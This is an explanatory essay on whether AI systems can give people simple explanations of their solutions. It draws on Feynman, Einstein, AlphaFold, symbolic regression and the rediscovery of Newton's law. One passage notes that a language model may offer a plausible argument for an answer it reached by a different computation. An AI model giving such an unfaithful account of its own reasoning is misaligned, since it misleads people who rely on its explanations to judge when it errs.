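# Can AI systems explain their solutions simply enough for people to understand them?

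## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI systems now answer scientific and mathematical questions that people could not, often without giving a reason that a person can follow. For example, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and predicts the shape into which the chain folds. A public database holds such predictions for more than 200 million proteins, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). Each prediction gives a biologist the shape but doesn't explain why the chain folds that way. Can the program explain it? If not, can somebody else work out an explanation, and would it be short enough to understand?

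The same questions come up over a chess move, an equation for a planet's orbit or a very long proof. In each case, people want a simplified explanation, meaning an account that is much shorter than the full solution and leaves things out so that a person can follow it.

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers give the network examples, and a training procedure automatically adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close to the correct ones. Whatever the network has learned about proteins is stored in these millions of numbers, and listing them would not explain its predictions. King observes that such networks often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that scientists have traditionally favoured.

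A language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word. Because it produces text, it can write an explanation of almost anything, including its own answers, but the explanation may not be true.

A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, raises a different difficulty. It includes all the reasons, but there may be many thousands of tiny ones, and a reader could confirm them all without seeing why the theorem holds.

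### Explaining the solution and explaining the system

Physicists accept that Einstein's thought experiment about a falling observer explains something about gravity, even though it doesn't explain how his brain worked. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, apply the same standard to machines. In their view, a human or artificial theorist can offer an intelligible theory without disclosing how it represents the concepts internally, "just as scientists need not submit measurements of their brain activity".

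A person who asks for an explanation might want one of two things. An explanation of the solution shows why the answer is right, whoever or whatever found it. An explanation of the system describes how the machine reached the answer. Kaiser and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. One program might multiply the numbers in turn with a loop. Another might define the factorial of 5 as 5 times the factorial of 4, the factorial of 4 as 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on. Someone who only needs the factorial can ignore this difference. The two programs need different explanations of the system, but the explanation of why 120 is right is the same for both.

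Kaiser and colleagues describe several ways scientists have responded to opaque but accurate predictors. Some accept the predictions without studying how the system makes them. Others try to understand the system, either by building networks that are easier to read or by probing trained ones to find which inputs drive the output. A smaller group uses the system to produce a mathematical theory that people can read and test for themselves. Kaiser and colleagues favour this last approach, in which people no more need to understand the system's inner workings than they need to study Einstein's neurons to understand his theories.

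That works well when the machine's output is a formula or a proof. It works less well for AlphaFold 2, because nobody has a written theory, separate from the network, that yields the same predictions. A person who wants to know why the predictions are right may therefore have to look inside the network.

A language model may give a good textbook argument for its answer even though it computed the answer in a different way. The argument then explains the solution but not the system. This may not matter to a reader who wants to check the answer, but it should matter a great deal to one who wants to know when the model will go wrong.

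### What counts as understanding

In February 1947 the physicist Richard Feynman wrote to a former classmate, Theodore Welton, about his struggles with the Dirac equation, which describes electrons in a way consistent with Einstein's relativity. *Feynman 1947 letter on path integral for the Dirac equation* (Jacobson, 2024) transcribes the letter in full. Feynman already had the equation, but he told Welton he was slow because he wanted to see it from as many points of view as possible. He said that understanding equations meant only being able to tell roughly how their solutions behave, "by some method other than solving them in detail".

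In *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, Feynman credited Paul Dirac with the idea that you understand an equation if you can figure out the characteristics of its solution without actually solving it. Feynman called this kind of physical understanding "completely unmathematical, imprecise, and inexact", but absolutely necessary for a physicist.

A cup of coffee cooling on a desk shows what the test asks for. A simple law for its temperature $T$ is

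$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - R),$$

where $t$ is time, $R$ is the temperature of the room and $k$ is a positive constant that depends on the cup. The left-hand side is the rate at which the temperature changes. While the coffee is hotter than the room, the right-hand side is negative, so the coffee cools. As $T$ gets closer to $R$ the right-hand side shrinks, so the cooling slows down. At $T = R$ it stops, so the coffee never gets colder than the room. Anyone who can see this much understands the law in Dirac's sense. Saying at what minute the coffee reaches 60 degrees takes an actual calculation.

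The philosophers de Regt and Dieks turned this physicists' rule of thumb into a general criterion in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003). A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. People can then understand a phenomenon if a theory of it is intelligible to them.

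The phrase "in a given context" matters because a theory can be intelligible to some people and not others. The coffee law is intelligible only to people who know what derivatives are, and de Regt and Dieks accept that a theory's intelligibility can also change over time. A law can therefore be short without being simple. In his letter, Feynman complained that physicists call the fundamental laws simple because they can write them in one line, when it takes eight years of college education to understand the symbols. Likewise, a machine that compresses its results into one line has not necessarily explained them to anybody.

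Feynman later suggested in an interview with the magazine *Omni* that Dirac had perhaps exaggerated, and that "maybe solving equations is experience you need to gain understanding" (quoted by a contributor to the mailing-list thread *What comes first, the equation or the explanation?*, 2011). If that's right, an explanation alone can't fully convey the intuitive picture, because part of it comes from having solved equations.

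The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a more hostile objection, that understanding is subjective, a psychological by-product of science. The criterion largely avoids this problem because it is based on what people can do, not how enlightened they feel. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) adopted it in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* for that reason, since an outsider can test whether scientists have understood an idea by looking at what they do with it. The paper describes an imaginary machine that finds the best material yet for storing energy. The discovery might revolutionise batteries, but it would not count as understanding if chemists could not use the underlying principles elsewhere without a computer.

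Even so, the criterion is fairly easy to meet. A person who can see that the coffee's temperature curve flattens out may still be unable to say when the coffee will be drinkable or how a lid would change the curve. Working understanding is the ability to use a theory on new problems, which means calculating and predicting with it, adapting it, and knowing where it fails. For the coffee, this includes knowing that a very hot open cup also loses heat by evaporation, which the simple law does not treat separately.

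None of this guarantees that the theory is true. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, accepts this and argues that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility rather than truth, so idealised and even fictional models can provide understanding. That seems correct for physics, where useful fictions are common. But when an explanation concerns a machine's answer that nobody can check by intuition, intelligibility is not enough, and the explanation must also meet a second standard.

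Fidelity is how closely a simplified explanation agrees with the thing it explains, over a stated range of cases. Suppose coffee starts at 90 degrees Celsius in a room at 20 degrees, with $k$ equal to 0.05 per minute. Newton's law of cooling gives an initial cooling rate of 3.5 degrees a minute, which could be simplified to the rule that coffee loses 3.5 degrees every minute. After two minutes the rule gives 83 degrees and the law gives 83.3, but after half an hour the rule gives minus 15 and the law gives about 36. The rule therefore has high fidelity to the law over the first couple of minutes and almost none over half an hour. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems. The rule sounds equally sensible over both periods, so a reader can't infer its fidelity from its plausibility.

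Fidelity also depends on what is being explained. An explanation of the solution has to match the facts or the proof, while an explanation of the system has to match what the system does, including its mistakes. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a system that gives wrong answers.

In 1988, the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning, based partly on whether people can understand and learn from a system's hypotheses. A system reaches the weak grade if its predictions improve as it receives more data. For the strong grade, it must also state its hypotheses in symbols that people can read. The ultra-strong grade requires the system to teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied the same data without the lesson. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) places most modern machine learning in the weak grade,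 including AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

The top grade requires a comparison with an unaided learner because people learn from examples anyway, and a lesson deserves no credit for that. A lesson can also leave people worse off than learning alone, as *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai, 2020) found for machine-made lessons on simple two-person games. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by language models fell short as teaching material for finding faults in circuits.

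Michie's test measures working understanding, at least on the task tested, but not fidelity to the machine. A lesson could raise people's scores while describing a method the machine never used.

### Will people be able to follow?

In 2022 several scientists made predictions about whether explanation would keep pace with AI, and they disagreed sharply.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis* episode, Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was hopeful that people could understand AI's solutions. He recalled playing speed chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. A reasonably good player can't come up with Kasparov's move, Hassabis said, but can follow it once Kasparov explains it. He thought people might be able to follow an AI's explanations in the same way, though the gap would be far larger. He also cited Feynman's view that explaining a complex topic simply is one of the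 best signs of understanding it. If so, we could expect a more intelligent machine to explain things clearly. But Hassabis said there may be things that nobody can understand for reasons of fundamental physics, such as what lies outside the universe.

The comparison assumes that the explainer and the listener share many concepts. Kasparov and the weaker player both think in terms of threats, weak squares and plans, and Kasparov learned the game from people who talked that way. A network that has taught itself may have no such vocabulary for explaining its solutions.

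Krenn and colleagues went further than Hassabis by proposing that a machine has gained scientific understanding if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. In their test, a human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions teacher and student separately. If the referee finds no difference in the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the teacher has scientific understanding. Krenn and colleagues knew of no machine at the time that had acquired new understanding of this kind on its own.

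Strictly speaking, the proposal allows for a machine that understands something but can't explain it. Krenn and colleagues believe, however, that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, even if it lies far beyond what human experts now know. This belief is hard to refute, because whenever a machine fails to explain its answer, a defender can reply that it never understood the answer. Krenn and colleagues also set aside whether the machine's explanation is true. Their test therefore measures little about fidelity, since a machine might pass by fluently teaching a false theory.

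The physicist Schwartz (2022) replied to them directly in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, with a main example from particle physics. Top quarks are particles that decay almost at once, so physicists identify them from the debris. The traditional method uses what physicists know about the decay, for example by looking for signs of another particle, the W boson. The newer method trains a network on simulated collisions without building in this knowledge, and the network does significantly better.

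Physicists want to know why the network gives the answers it does. They can explore its internal representations, fit a formula to its outputs, or score how much each input contributes. They hope that a few measurable quantities with a clear meaning, such as the evidence for a W boson, would do as well as the network if combined properly. Schwartz thinks this hope misses the point, because the network always does better than the few simple quantities people extract, and that extra performance is what makes it worth having. Schwartz predicted that the gap will only grow.

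Schwartz reasons that a Nobel laureate and a child have the same cognitive capacity on evolutionary timescales, so we can learn little about machines from the fact that one can teach the other. Schwartz asks why we should expect machines to explain things to us when we don't expect people to teach calculus to a cat. Physicists value symmetries and good notation because they break a problem into pieces people can handle, but a machine may not need them.

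The top-quark example is good evidence for a gap in one kind of problem, where accuracy may come from adding up many weak clues. It is weaker evidence about proofs and exact formulas, which may or may not have a short reason behind them. Schwartz supported the wider forecast with what he called a crude estimate, comparing the number of parameters in language models with the number of synapses in brains. Cats are also an imperfect comparison for humans, since they have no language or mathematics to build on.

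The two sides are also talking partly about different things. Krenn and colleagues mostly want new ideas that scientists can use, so they need an explanation of the solution. Schwartz's argument applies most strongly to attempts to explain the system, where anything a short account omits counts as a loss.

Still, the positions lead to different predictions. If Hassabis and Krenn and colleagues are right, people should be able to learn things from a machine's best work that they could not have found alone, and apply them to new problems. If Schwartz is right, the simple accounts that people extract should perform worse than the machine, and the gap should grow as machines improve. Both predictions could be true. A chess player might learn an idea from a program and win more games with it, but still lose to the program. It is therefore worth measuring separately how much a lesson helps the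 person and how much of the machine's performance the lesson preserves.

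## What Einstein's and Feynman's simple pictures convey and what they leave out

Two short, intuitive explanations that physicists admire make a useful standard for judging the explanations AI systems produce. Albert Einstein explained part of his theory of gravity by imagining a person falling off a roof. Richard Feynman explained how glass reflects light by drawing little arrows. We have the full theory behind each picture, so we can work out where the picture is right, where it is wrong and what someone can do after learning it.

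### The falling observer

In 1907 Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, his theory of space and time for observers who move at constant velocity, and wanted to extend it to acceleration. He realised that for a person falling freely from a roof there is no gravitational field, at least in the immediate surroundings. He later called this "the happiest thought of my life" (quoted in Zahavy, 2026, *LLMs can't jump*). If the person lets go of a coin, it seems to float alongside them, because all bodies fall with the same acceleration.

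In the reverse case, a rocket pulls a windowless lift upwards through empty space, far from any planet, accelerating it at a steady 9.8 metres per second per second. When a passenger lets go of a coin, the floor comes up to meet it, and to the passenger the coin seems to fall just as it would on Earth. The equivalence principle is the assumption that no experiment inside a small enough lift can distinguish this situation from being at rest on Earth.

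Einstein (1911), in *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light*, made the same comparison with two coordinate systems instead of a lift, one at rest in a uniform gravitational field and the other accelerating through empty space. He knowingly simplified his explanation, warning that the whole argument would be rather hard to follow and that he would therefore give only a few elementary considerations.

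The principle is useful because the lift in empty space is easy to analyse. Suppose a lamp on the floor sends light up to a detector on the ceiling, a height $h$ above it. Light travels at speed $c$, so the trip takes about $h/c$ seconds. If the lift accelerates at a rate $g$, it gains a speed of $gh/c$ in that time. When the light arrives, the ceiling is therefore moving away faster than the lamp was when the light left. The detector registers a lower frequency, for the same reason that a siren sounds lower when the ambulance is driving away. At speeds far below that of light, the fractional drop in frequency is the speed gained divided by $c$:

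$$\frac{\Delta f}{f} = \frac{gh/c}{c} = \frac{gh}{c^2}.$$

By the equivalence principle, the same must happen in a building on Earth, even though nothing there is moving. Light that climbs from the cellar to the roof arrives with a lower frequency. No wave crests disappear on the way up, so fewer can arrive each second than left only if a second lasts longer in the cellar than on the roof, which means that a clock in the cellar runs slower.

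In 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka tested the formula with gamma rays in a tower at Harvard. The height was 22.5 metres, so the predicted shift was

$$\frac{9.81 \times 22.5}{(3.00 \times 10^8)^2} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-15}.$$

They sent gamma rays both up and down the tower and compared the results, which doubled the expected difference to about 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁵. They measured 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, with an uncertainty of about 10 per cent. A later version of the experiment confirmed the prediction to within about 1 per cent.

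A reader who has followed Einstein's argument about falling off a roof can apply it to new cases. For example, they can work out that a clock a kilometre up a mountain gains about 3.4 microseconds a year on one at sea level.

### Starlight passing the Sun

The lift also shows that gravity bends light. While a beam crosses the accelerating lift, the lift moves up, so the beam hits the far wall slightly lower than it started. By the equivalence principle, light must also fall in a gravitational field. Einstein concluded this in 1907 but thought the Earth's effect was far too small to observe, according to the introduction to a Princeton University Press volume of his papers. In 1911 he realised that astronomers could look for the effect near the Sun, because stars close to its edge become visible during a total eclipse.

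To estimate the bending, suppose that light falls at every point with the acceleration that gravity has there. Let $M$ be the Sun's mass, $G$ the gravitational constant, $b$ the closest distance between the ray and the Sun's centre, and $x$ the distance along the ray from that closest point. Adding up the sideways speed that the light gains and dividing by $c$ gives the angle:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{c^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{GMb}{(b^2+x^2)^{3/2}}\,dx = \frac{2GM}{c^2 b}.$$

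For a ray that grazes the Sun, this is 4.24 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or about 0.875 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein derived the same formula differently. Clocks run slower near the Sun, so light there travels more slowly as measured by distant clocks. An editorial note in the Princeton edition, *Einstein on the Static Field*, gives his relation, which for the Sun amounts to a speed of $c\,(1 - GM/rc^2)$ at distance $r$. The side of a light wave nearer the Sun lags behind the other side, which turns the wave towards the Sun. Einstein printed the result as 4 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or 0.83 arcseconds. Rounding 4.24 down to 4 would account for the difference.

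General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, gives 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much. In this theory, light's speed near the Sun, measured in the same way, is about $c\,(1 - 2GM/rc^2)$. Half of the reduction comes from clocks slowing and half from space curving. Euclid's geometry fails slightly near the Sun, so a circle around the Sun is a little shorter than 2π times its measured radius.

The lift is too small for this to be noticeable. Inside it, Euclid's rules hold almost perfectly, and the light falls at the rate expected from the picture. The mistake is to line up many such lifts along the ray and add up the bending as if they all stood in flat space. In curved space, each lift is slightly tilted relative to the next, and over the whole path these tilts double the total bending.

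The tower calculation remains correct because it depends only on how clocks at different heights compare. For ordinary moving objects, the effect of curved space is roughly $v^2/c^2$ times the effect on clocks, where $v$ is the object's speed. This ratio is about one in a hundred million for the Earth in its orbit. For light it is one, so the two effects are about the same size.

So the same picture is accurate in the tower and wrong by a factor of two near the Sun, and a reader can't tell from the picture alone which result to trust. Einstein did say that his relationships were valid only in first approximation, but that kind of warning covers small corrections, and the part he had left out was as large as the part he had kept. The words "immediate surroundings" in his happiest thought are a better clue, but a reader can't tell from them how large the error will be.

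Comparing different pictures would not have exposed the mistake either. More than a century earlier, Johann Georg von Soldner had treated light as an ordinary Newtonian particle and calculated almost the same deflection by the Sun as Einstein did in 1911 (Jaki, 1978, *Johann Georg von Soldner and the Gravitational Bending of Light*). Einstein's full theory revealed the error, and measurements settled the matter. Two British expeditions to the 1919 eclipse found deflections of about 1.6 and 2.0 arcseconds, which fitted the full theory much better than the 1911 value, which was half as large.

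### Feynman's arrows

Feynman's book *QED* (1985) is about quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact. It begins with light reflecting from glass. If you shine light of a single colour straight at a block of glass, about 4 of every 100 photons, or particles of light, bounce back from the front surface. With a sheet of glass, which also has a back surface, the number varies between 0 and 16 depending on the sheet's thickness, though you might expect about 8 from two surfaces. At some thicknesses, adding the second surface somehow stops the first one from reflecting.

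Feynman draws an arrow for each way an event can happen. *QED by Richard Feynman* (2010), a reader's summary, describes the rules. An imaginary stopwatch has a single hand that spins while a photon travels, and the arrow points in the direction of the hand when the photon arrives. Feynman then puts the arrows head to tail and draws a final arrow from the start of the first to the end of the last. The square of the final arrow's length is the probability of the event.

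For one surface there is one arrow, of length 0.2, and 0.2² is 0.04, or 4 per cent. A sheet has two surfaces and therefore two arrows of about this length. If they point the same way, the final arrow has length 0.4 and the probability is 16 per cent. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel and nothing comes back. For an angle $\theta$ between them, the probability is

$$P = 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 2(0.2)(0.2)\cos\theta = 0.08\,(1+\cos\theta).$$

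The thickness of the glass sets the angle. A further rule is that reflection from the front surface reverses the arrow. In extremely thin glass the two routes take almost the same time, so the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. In thicker glass the photon that goes to the back surface takes longer, and its hand turns further. Red light with a wavelength of 650 nanometres in air has a wavelength of about 433 nanometres in glass. At a thickness of 108 nanometres the round trip to the back surface adds half a turn, so the arrows line up and reflection peaks. At 217 nanometres it adds a full turn and the reflection vanishes again. The hand turns faster for blue light, so blue peaks at other thicknesses, which is why soap bubbles show colours.

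The two arrows are still a simplification, because they leave out photons that bounce back and forth inside the glass. Including these routes lowers the maximum reflection from 16 per cent to about 14.8. Feynman adds the extra bounces later in the book, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *QED reflection of light in glass*. When the reflection arrows cancel, the arrows for passing through the glass add up to 0.96 + 0.04, or 1, so every photon gets through.

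Readers can correct Feynman's picture by drawing more arrows under the same rules. They can't correct Einstein's picture of a falling observer in a similar way, because thinking harder about a single lift won't reveal the curvature of space around the Sun.

However, the arrows don't explain everything a reader might want to know, such as how the back surface affects a photon's chance of being reflected. In a passage that Malakai, a reader of the book, quotes on a physics forum, Feynman admits that physicists have no good model of reflection by two surfaces and just calculate the probability. Feynman also insists that light is made of particles, which the physicist Styer, in *Elucidation of Some Tricky Points*, considers a teaching mistake. The word "particle" suggests a marble, but a quantum particle might not even have a position. A reader who thinks of marbles may calculate correctly and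 still misunderstand what is happening.

### Counting beans

The blog post *Feynman On What "Science" Is* (2014) reproduces a passage in which Feynman compared his method with the work of Maya astronomers. The Maya noticed that five cycles of Venus take almost exactly eight years of 365 days (5 × 584 and 8 × 365 are both 2,920). Their priests predicted when Venus would appear by doing arithmetic with bars and dots, using rules that took years to learn.

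Suppose someone who can't subtract asks a priest what 584 minus 236 means. The priest could teach them the rules, or could tell them to put 584 beans in a pot, take out 236 and count what is left. Counting beans is slow, but it is easy to understand and gives the same answer.

This is an unusually good kind of simplified explanation because it gives up speed rather than accuracy. Feynman was trying to do the same for physics. In his introduction to a later edition of Feynman's *QED*, the physicist Anthony Zee quotes Feynman's complaint that popular books achieve "apparent simplicity only by describing something different". Einstein's lift does describe something different once you apply it to the whole region around the Sun.

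Zee makes a similar comparison. You could multiply 564 by 253 by putting 253 pebbles in each of 564 jars and counting them all. You would understand multiplication, but counting 142,692 pebbles would be too slow for an accountant's work. Zee also points out that Feynman doesn't build everything up from such simple steps. Feynman's book states how the arrow for a photon travelling between two points depends on their separation in space and time, while a textbook derives it.

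Readers who have learned Feynman's arrows can calculate the reflection from a thin sheet, explain the colours of a soap bubble and see why a lens focuses light. They can't work out the energy levels of an atom with them, because the diagrams would become what Feynman called "a complete mess". Physicists use Schrödinger's equation for that. Zee once asked Feynman how to handle a certain problem by adding up paths, and Feynman had no answer, although beginning students solve it easily with Schrödinger's equation.

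Someone who has learned about the falling observer can compare clocks at different heights and predict that light bends. But they can't calculate how much it bends near the Sun, or the slow turning of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory left unexplained. Nor do they know how matter produces a gravitational field. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein set for his theory by 1913, and the equivalence principle is only one of them.

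Both readers partly meet the Dirac-Feynman criterion, since they can see roughly how some solutions behave without solving the equations. But their working understanding covers much less than the theory does. Conversely, Zee complains that generations of physicists learned to calculate with Feynman's diagrams, a shorthand for interactions between particles, without understanding the theory behind them.

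### Which came first, the picture or the theory?

The image of a falling observer guided Einstein's discovery. He recounted it years later, but his 1907 review already contains the equivalence assumption, so he didn't invent the story afterwards. The lift is a later refinement. His popular 1917 book uses a large chest on a rope, and the lift appears in the book he wrote with Leopold Infeld in 1938.

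The picture also misled Einstein. As Zahavy recounts, Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help with the mathematics of curvature in 1912. Together they found nearly the right equations but rejected them, because the equations didn't seem to reduce to Newton's law in weak, unchanging fields. They had wrongly assumed that space stays flat in such fields, as it had in the theory that gave Einstein 0.83 arcseconds. He didn't find the correct equations until November 1915.

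Feynman's case is more mixed. In his Nobel lecture, he said he had worked on the problem for about eight years before the final publication in 1947. According to Zee, he developed the idea of adding up all possible paths in 1941, after a visiting physicist told him about an earlier suggestion by Paul Dirac. The arrows in *QED* came four decades later. They are complex numbers, which physicists had used all along, drawn for readers who have never learned about them.

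Feynman's diagrams also needed work by others. Plus' *Quantum pictures* gives the example of two electrons that exchange a photon. The calculation has to include every place where the first electron might emit the photon and every place where the second might absorb it, so the expression is unwieldy. A small drawing can stand for the whole expression. *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise* traces how the drawings became a general method only after Freeman Dyson had systematised them and updated their theoretical basis.

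A picture can therefore explain an answer well without showing how anyone found it. The arrows explain reflection even though they came after the answer. If a machine finds a result without a picture, people could still supply one afterwards, provided one exists.

### Could a language model have had Einstein's idea?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models could not have come up with the physical assumptions behind general relativity. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws out the consequences of given assumptions, induction finds general patterns in data, and abduction proposes a new assumption to explain something puzzling. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, but coming up with those assumptions requires abduction.

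Zahavy argues that induction wouldn't have supplied Einstein's assumptions, because Newton's theory fitted the data extremely well. Astronomers had attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system designed only to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to correct, and might well have added a planet too. Deduction wouldn't have supplied the assumptions either, because it starts from them. Zahavy concludes that Einstein got the equivalence principle by mentally simulating what a falling or accelerating body feels, and that language models have no such experience to draw on.

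As a remedy, Zahavy suggests giving AI systems a simulated world in which they can act, for instance by cutting the cable of the lift. *Einstein World Models* (2026), named after Einstein's thought experiment about chasing a beam of light, proposes a related idea, which is to let language models picture a scene as part of their reasoning.

The point about data is stronger than the point about bodies. Balani and Panda (2026) reply in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* that Max Planck needed no bodily experience to propose in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed units. They say he was responding to classical physics' prediction that a hot body would radiate infinite energy. Historians doubt that this problem drove Planck, who was also trying to account for new measurements, but in either case he wasn't imagining how anything felt.

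Balani and Panda also report a reply by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum theory. Feynman's derivation shows that the equations don't depend on the falling observer, though it doesn't show that anyone could have found them that way in 1915, when the quantum theory he used did not exist.

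Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that having a body is not the only route to such ideas, because a good diagram can also reveal that two things are the same. Farmer describes a model that looked at a figure from research on gravitational waves, then proposed and verified that the mathematical structure at the centre of the figure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass. Farmer offers this as a single possible counterexample, not as proof of a general ability.

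A larger test, in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), used 259 problems to see whether fourteen models would drop their usual answer when the stated conditions ruled it out. Several did so correctly, but the testers had supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to think of his own.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a more direct experiment, which he calls the "Einstein Test". According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, a developer would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity. This would be a hard test, but it wouldn't settle Zahavy's question, because Einstein had published the equivalence principle twice by the end of 1911 and the model could read about it. The training data would have to stop before 1907 to test whether a machine can have the happiest thought for itself.

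## Planetary orbits: recovered equations and a predictor without a law

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether people can learn a law from a machine, because Isaac Newton published the answer in 1687. In one project, a computer returned Newton's law of gravitation as a formula. In another, a neural network learned to predict orbits very accurately, but researchers couldn't get a sensible law of gravity out of it.

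### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits data or the outputs of a trained network. For example, the data could be each planet's average distance from the Sun, $a$, in units of the Earth's distance, and the time it takes to go round the Sun, $T$. Jupiter is 5.2 units away and takes 11.9 years, and Saturn is 9.5 units away and takes 29.4 years. The computer has to find a formula that gives $T$ from $a$.

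A person first chooses which variables and operations the formula may contain, such as $a$, multiplication and square roots. The computer then builds candidate formulas and measures how far each is from the data. For the six planets known in 1600, $T = a$ is wrong by 37 per cent on average, and $T = a \times a$ by 69 per cent. But $T = a \times \sqrt{a}$ is within about 0.1 per cent for every planet. This is Johannes Kepler's third law, from 1619, which textbooks usually write as $T^2 = a^3$.

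A longer formula can nearly always fit the data better, so the computer can't choose by smallest error alone. A formula with six adjustable constants could match all six planets exactly, including any measurement errors, and still be far off for Uranus. So the search also counts the symbols in each formula and keeps the most accurate one of each length, which gives a list that runs from short and crude to long and accurate.

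The last step is to choose one formula from the list. PySR, a widely used program, scores each formula by dividing its improvement in accuracy over the next shorter formula by the number of extra symbols. In the planet example, going from $a$ to $a \times \sqrt{a}$ adds three symbols and removes almost all the error, so Kepler's law scores very well. Adding more symbols would barely improve the accuracy.

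The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with length. With 11 symbols to choose from, there are about 35 trillion strings of 13 symbols, although most aren't valid formulas. PySR therefore uses a kind of artificial evolution, making random changes to a population of formulas and keeping the ones that do well. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe another common method, sparse regression, in which a person supplies a library of possible terms and the computer looks for the fewest that describe the data.

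In 2020 the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published a program called AI Feynman, which shortens the search by breaking the problem into pieces. According to *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), the program uses a neural network to test whether the unknown formula has helpful properties such as symmetry. For example, the gravitational force between two bodies stays the same if you move both of them a metre to the left. Once the program detects this, it can replace the two bodies' left-right positions with the difference between them, which leaves one fewer variable.

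Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. For each equation, they gave it a table of numbers calculated from the equation, along with the units of each variable. It recovered all 100, while earlier publicly available software recovered 71. On a harder set of 20 equations from other textbooks, it recovered 90 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the earlier software.

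Researchers were still using these equations as a benchmark in 2025, but recovering them is easier than making a real discovery. Some of the equations listed in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) are just the product of two variables. The benchmark also treats constants of nature, such as the speed of light, as variables, which *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) lists as a limitation. More importantly, someone had already chosen the right variables, and every problem was certain to have a short answer.

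One of the 100 equations is

$$I = I_1 + I_2 + 2\sqrt{I_1 I_2}\,\cos\theta.$$

This equation has the same form as Feynman's rule for adding two arrows, where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the squares of their lengths and $\theta$ is the angle between them. A program that recovers the equation can therefore predict how much light a sheet of glass reflects. But its output doesn't mention arrows or a photon having two routes, so a person would still have to supply that picture.

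### Newton's law from thirty years of motion

*Celestial Machine Learning* applied AI Feynman to Mars and recovered the equation of its orbit, which describes the planet's path but not the force that keeps it there. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to find the force in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, and kept the last three years to check the results.

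Before searching for a formula, they trained a graph network, a neural network designed for objects with links between them. They did this because formula searches are slow and they also had to work out the masses of the bodies. Every pair of bodies had a link, which made 465 links. For each link, the network took the relative position of the two bodies and produced an arrow with a length and direction. To predict each body's acceleration, the program added up the arrows acting on that body and divided the total by an adjustable number belonging to it.

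Newton's second law says that acceleration is force divided by mass. So if the predictions are right, the arrows correspond to forces and the adjustable numbers to masses. Training adjusted both until the predicted accelerations were within about 0.2 per cent of the true ones. The program was not given the masses, and the values it learned were wrong by about 9 per cent on average.

The worst mass estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. All bodies fall with the same acceleration whatever their mass, so a planet's mass can't be worked out from its own path, only from its pull on other bodies.

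In the second stage, Lemos and colleagues gave PySR 500 examples of the forces that the network had computed. PySR was free to combine the masses, the positions and the distance by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. It tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the highest score was

$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r.$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the masses, $\vec r$ is the arrow from one body to the other, $r$ is its length and $G$ is a constant. Because $\vec r$ has length $r$, the strength of the force is $G M_1 M_2 / r^2$, which is Newton's law. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell to 1.6 per cent.

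The formula also predicted orbits better than the network did. The network's orbits drifted from the true ones after several months, because small errors in each half-hour step built up. In the top-quark problem, by contrast, Schwartz found that the simple quantities physicists extract do worse than the network. The results differ because gravity follows a short law, so the network was wrong wherever it departed from that law, and the formula did better by not reproducing those departures exactly.

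Not all of this was discovery, because Lemos and colleagues built in some of the physics, as they acknowledge. They assumed Newton's second law and his third, which says that two bodies pull on each other equally hard in opposite directions. They gave the network only relative positions, so its forces couldn't depend on where the solar system is, and rotated the data at random during training so that no direction would be special. They also measured distances on a logarithmic scale and gave PySR the distance between the bodies as a ready-made variable. The design assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies, so it couldn't have represented a force that needs three.

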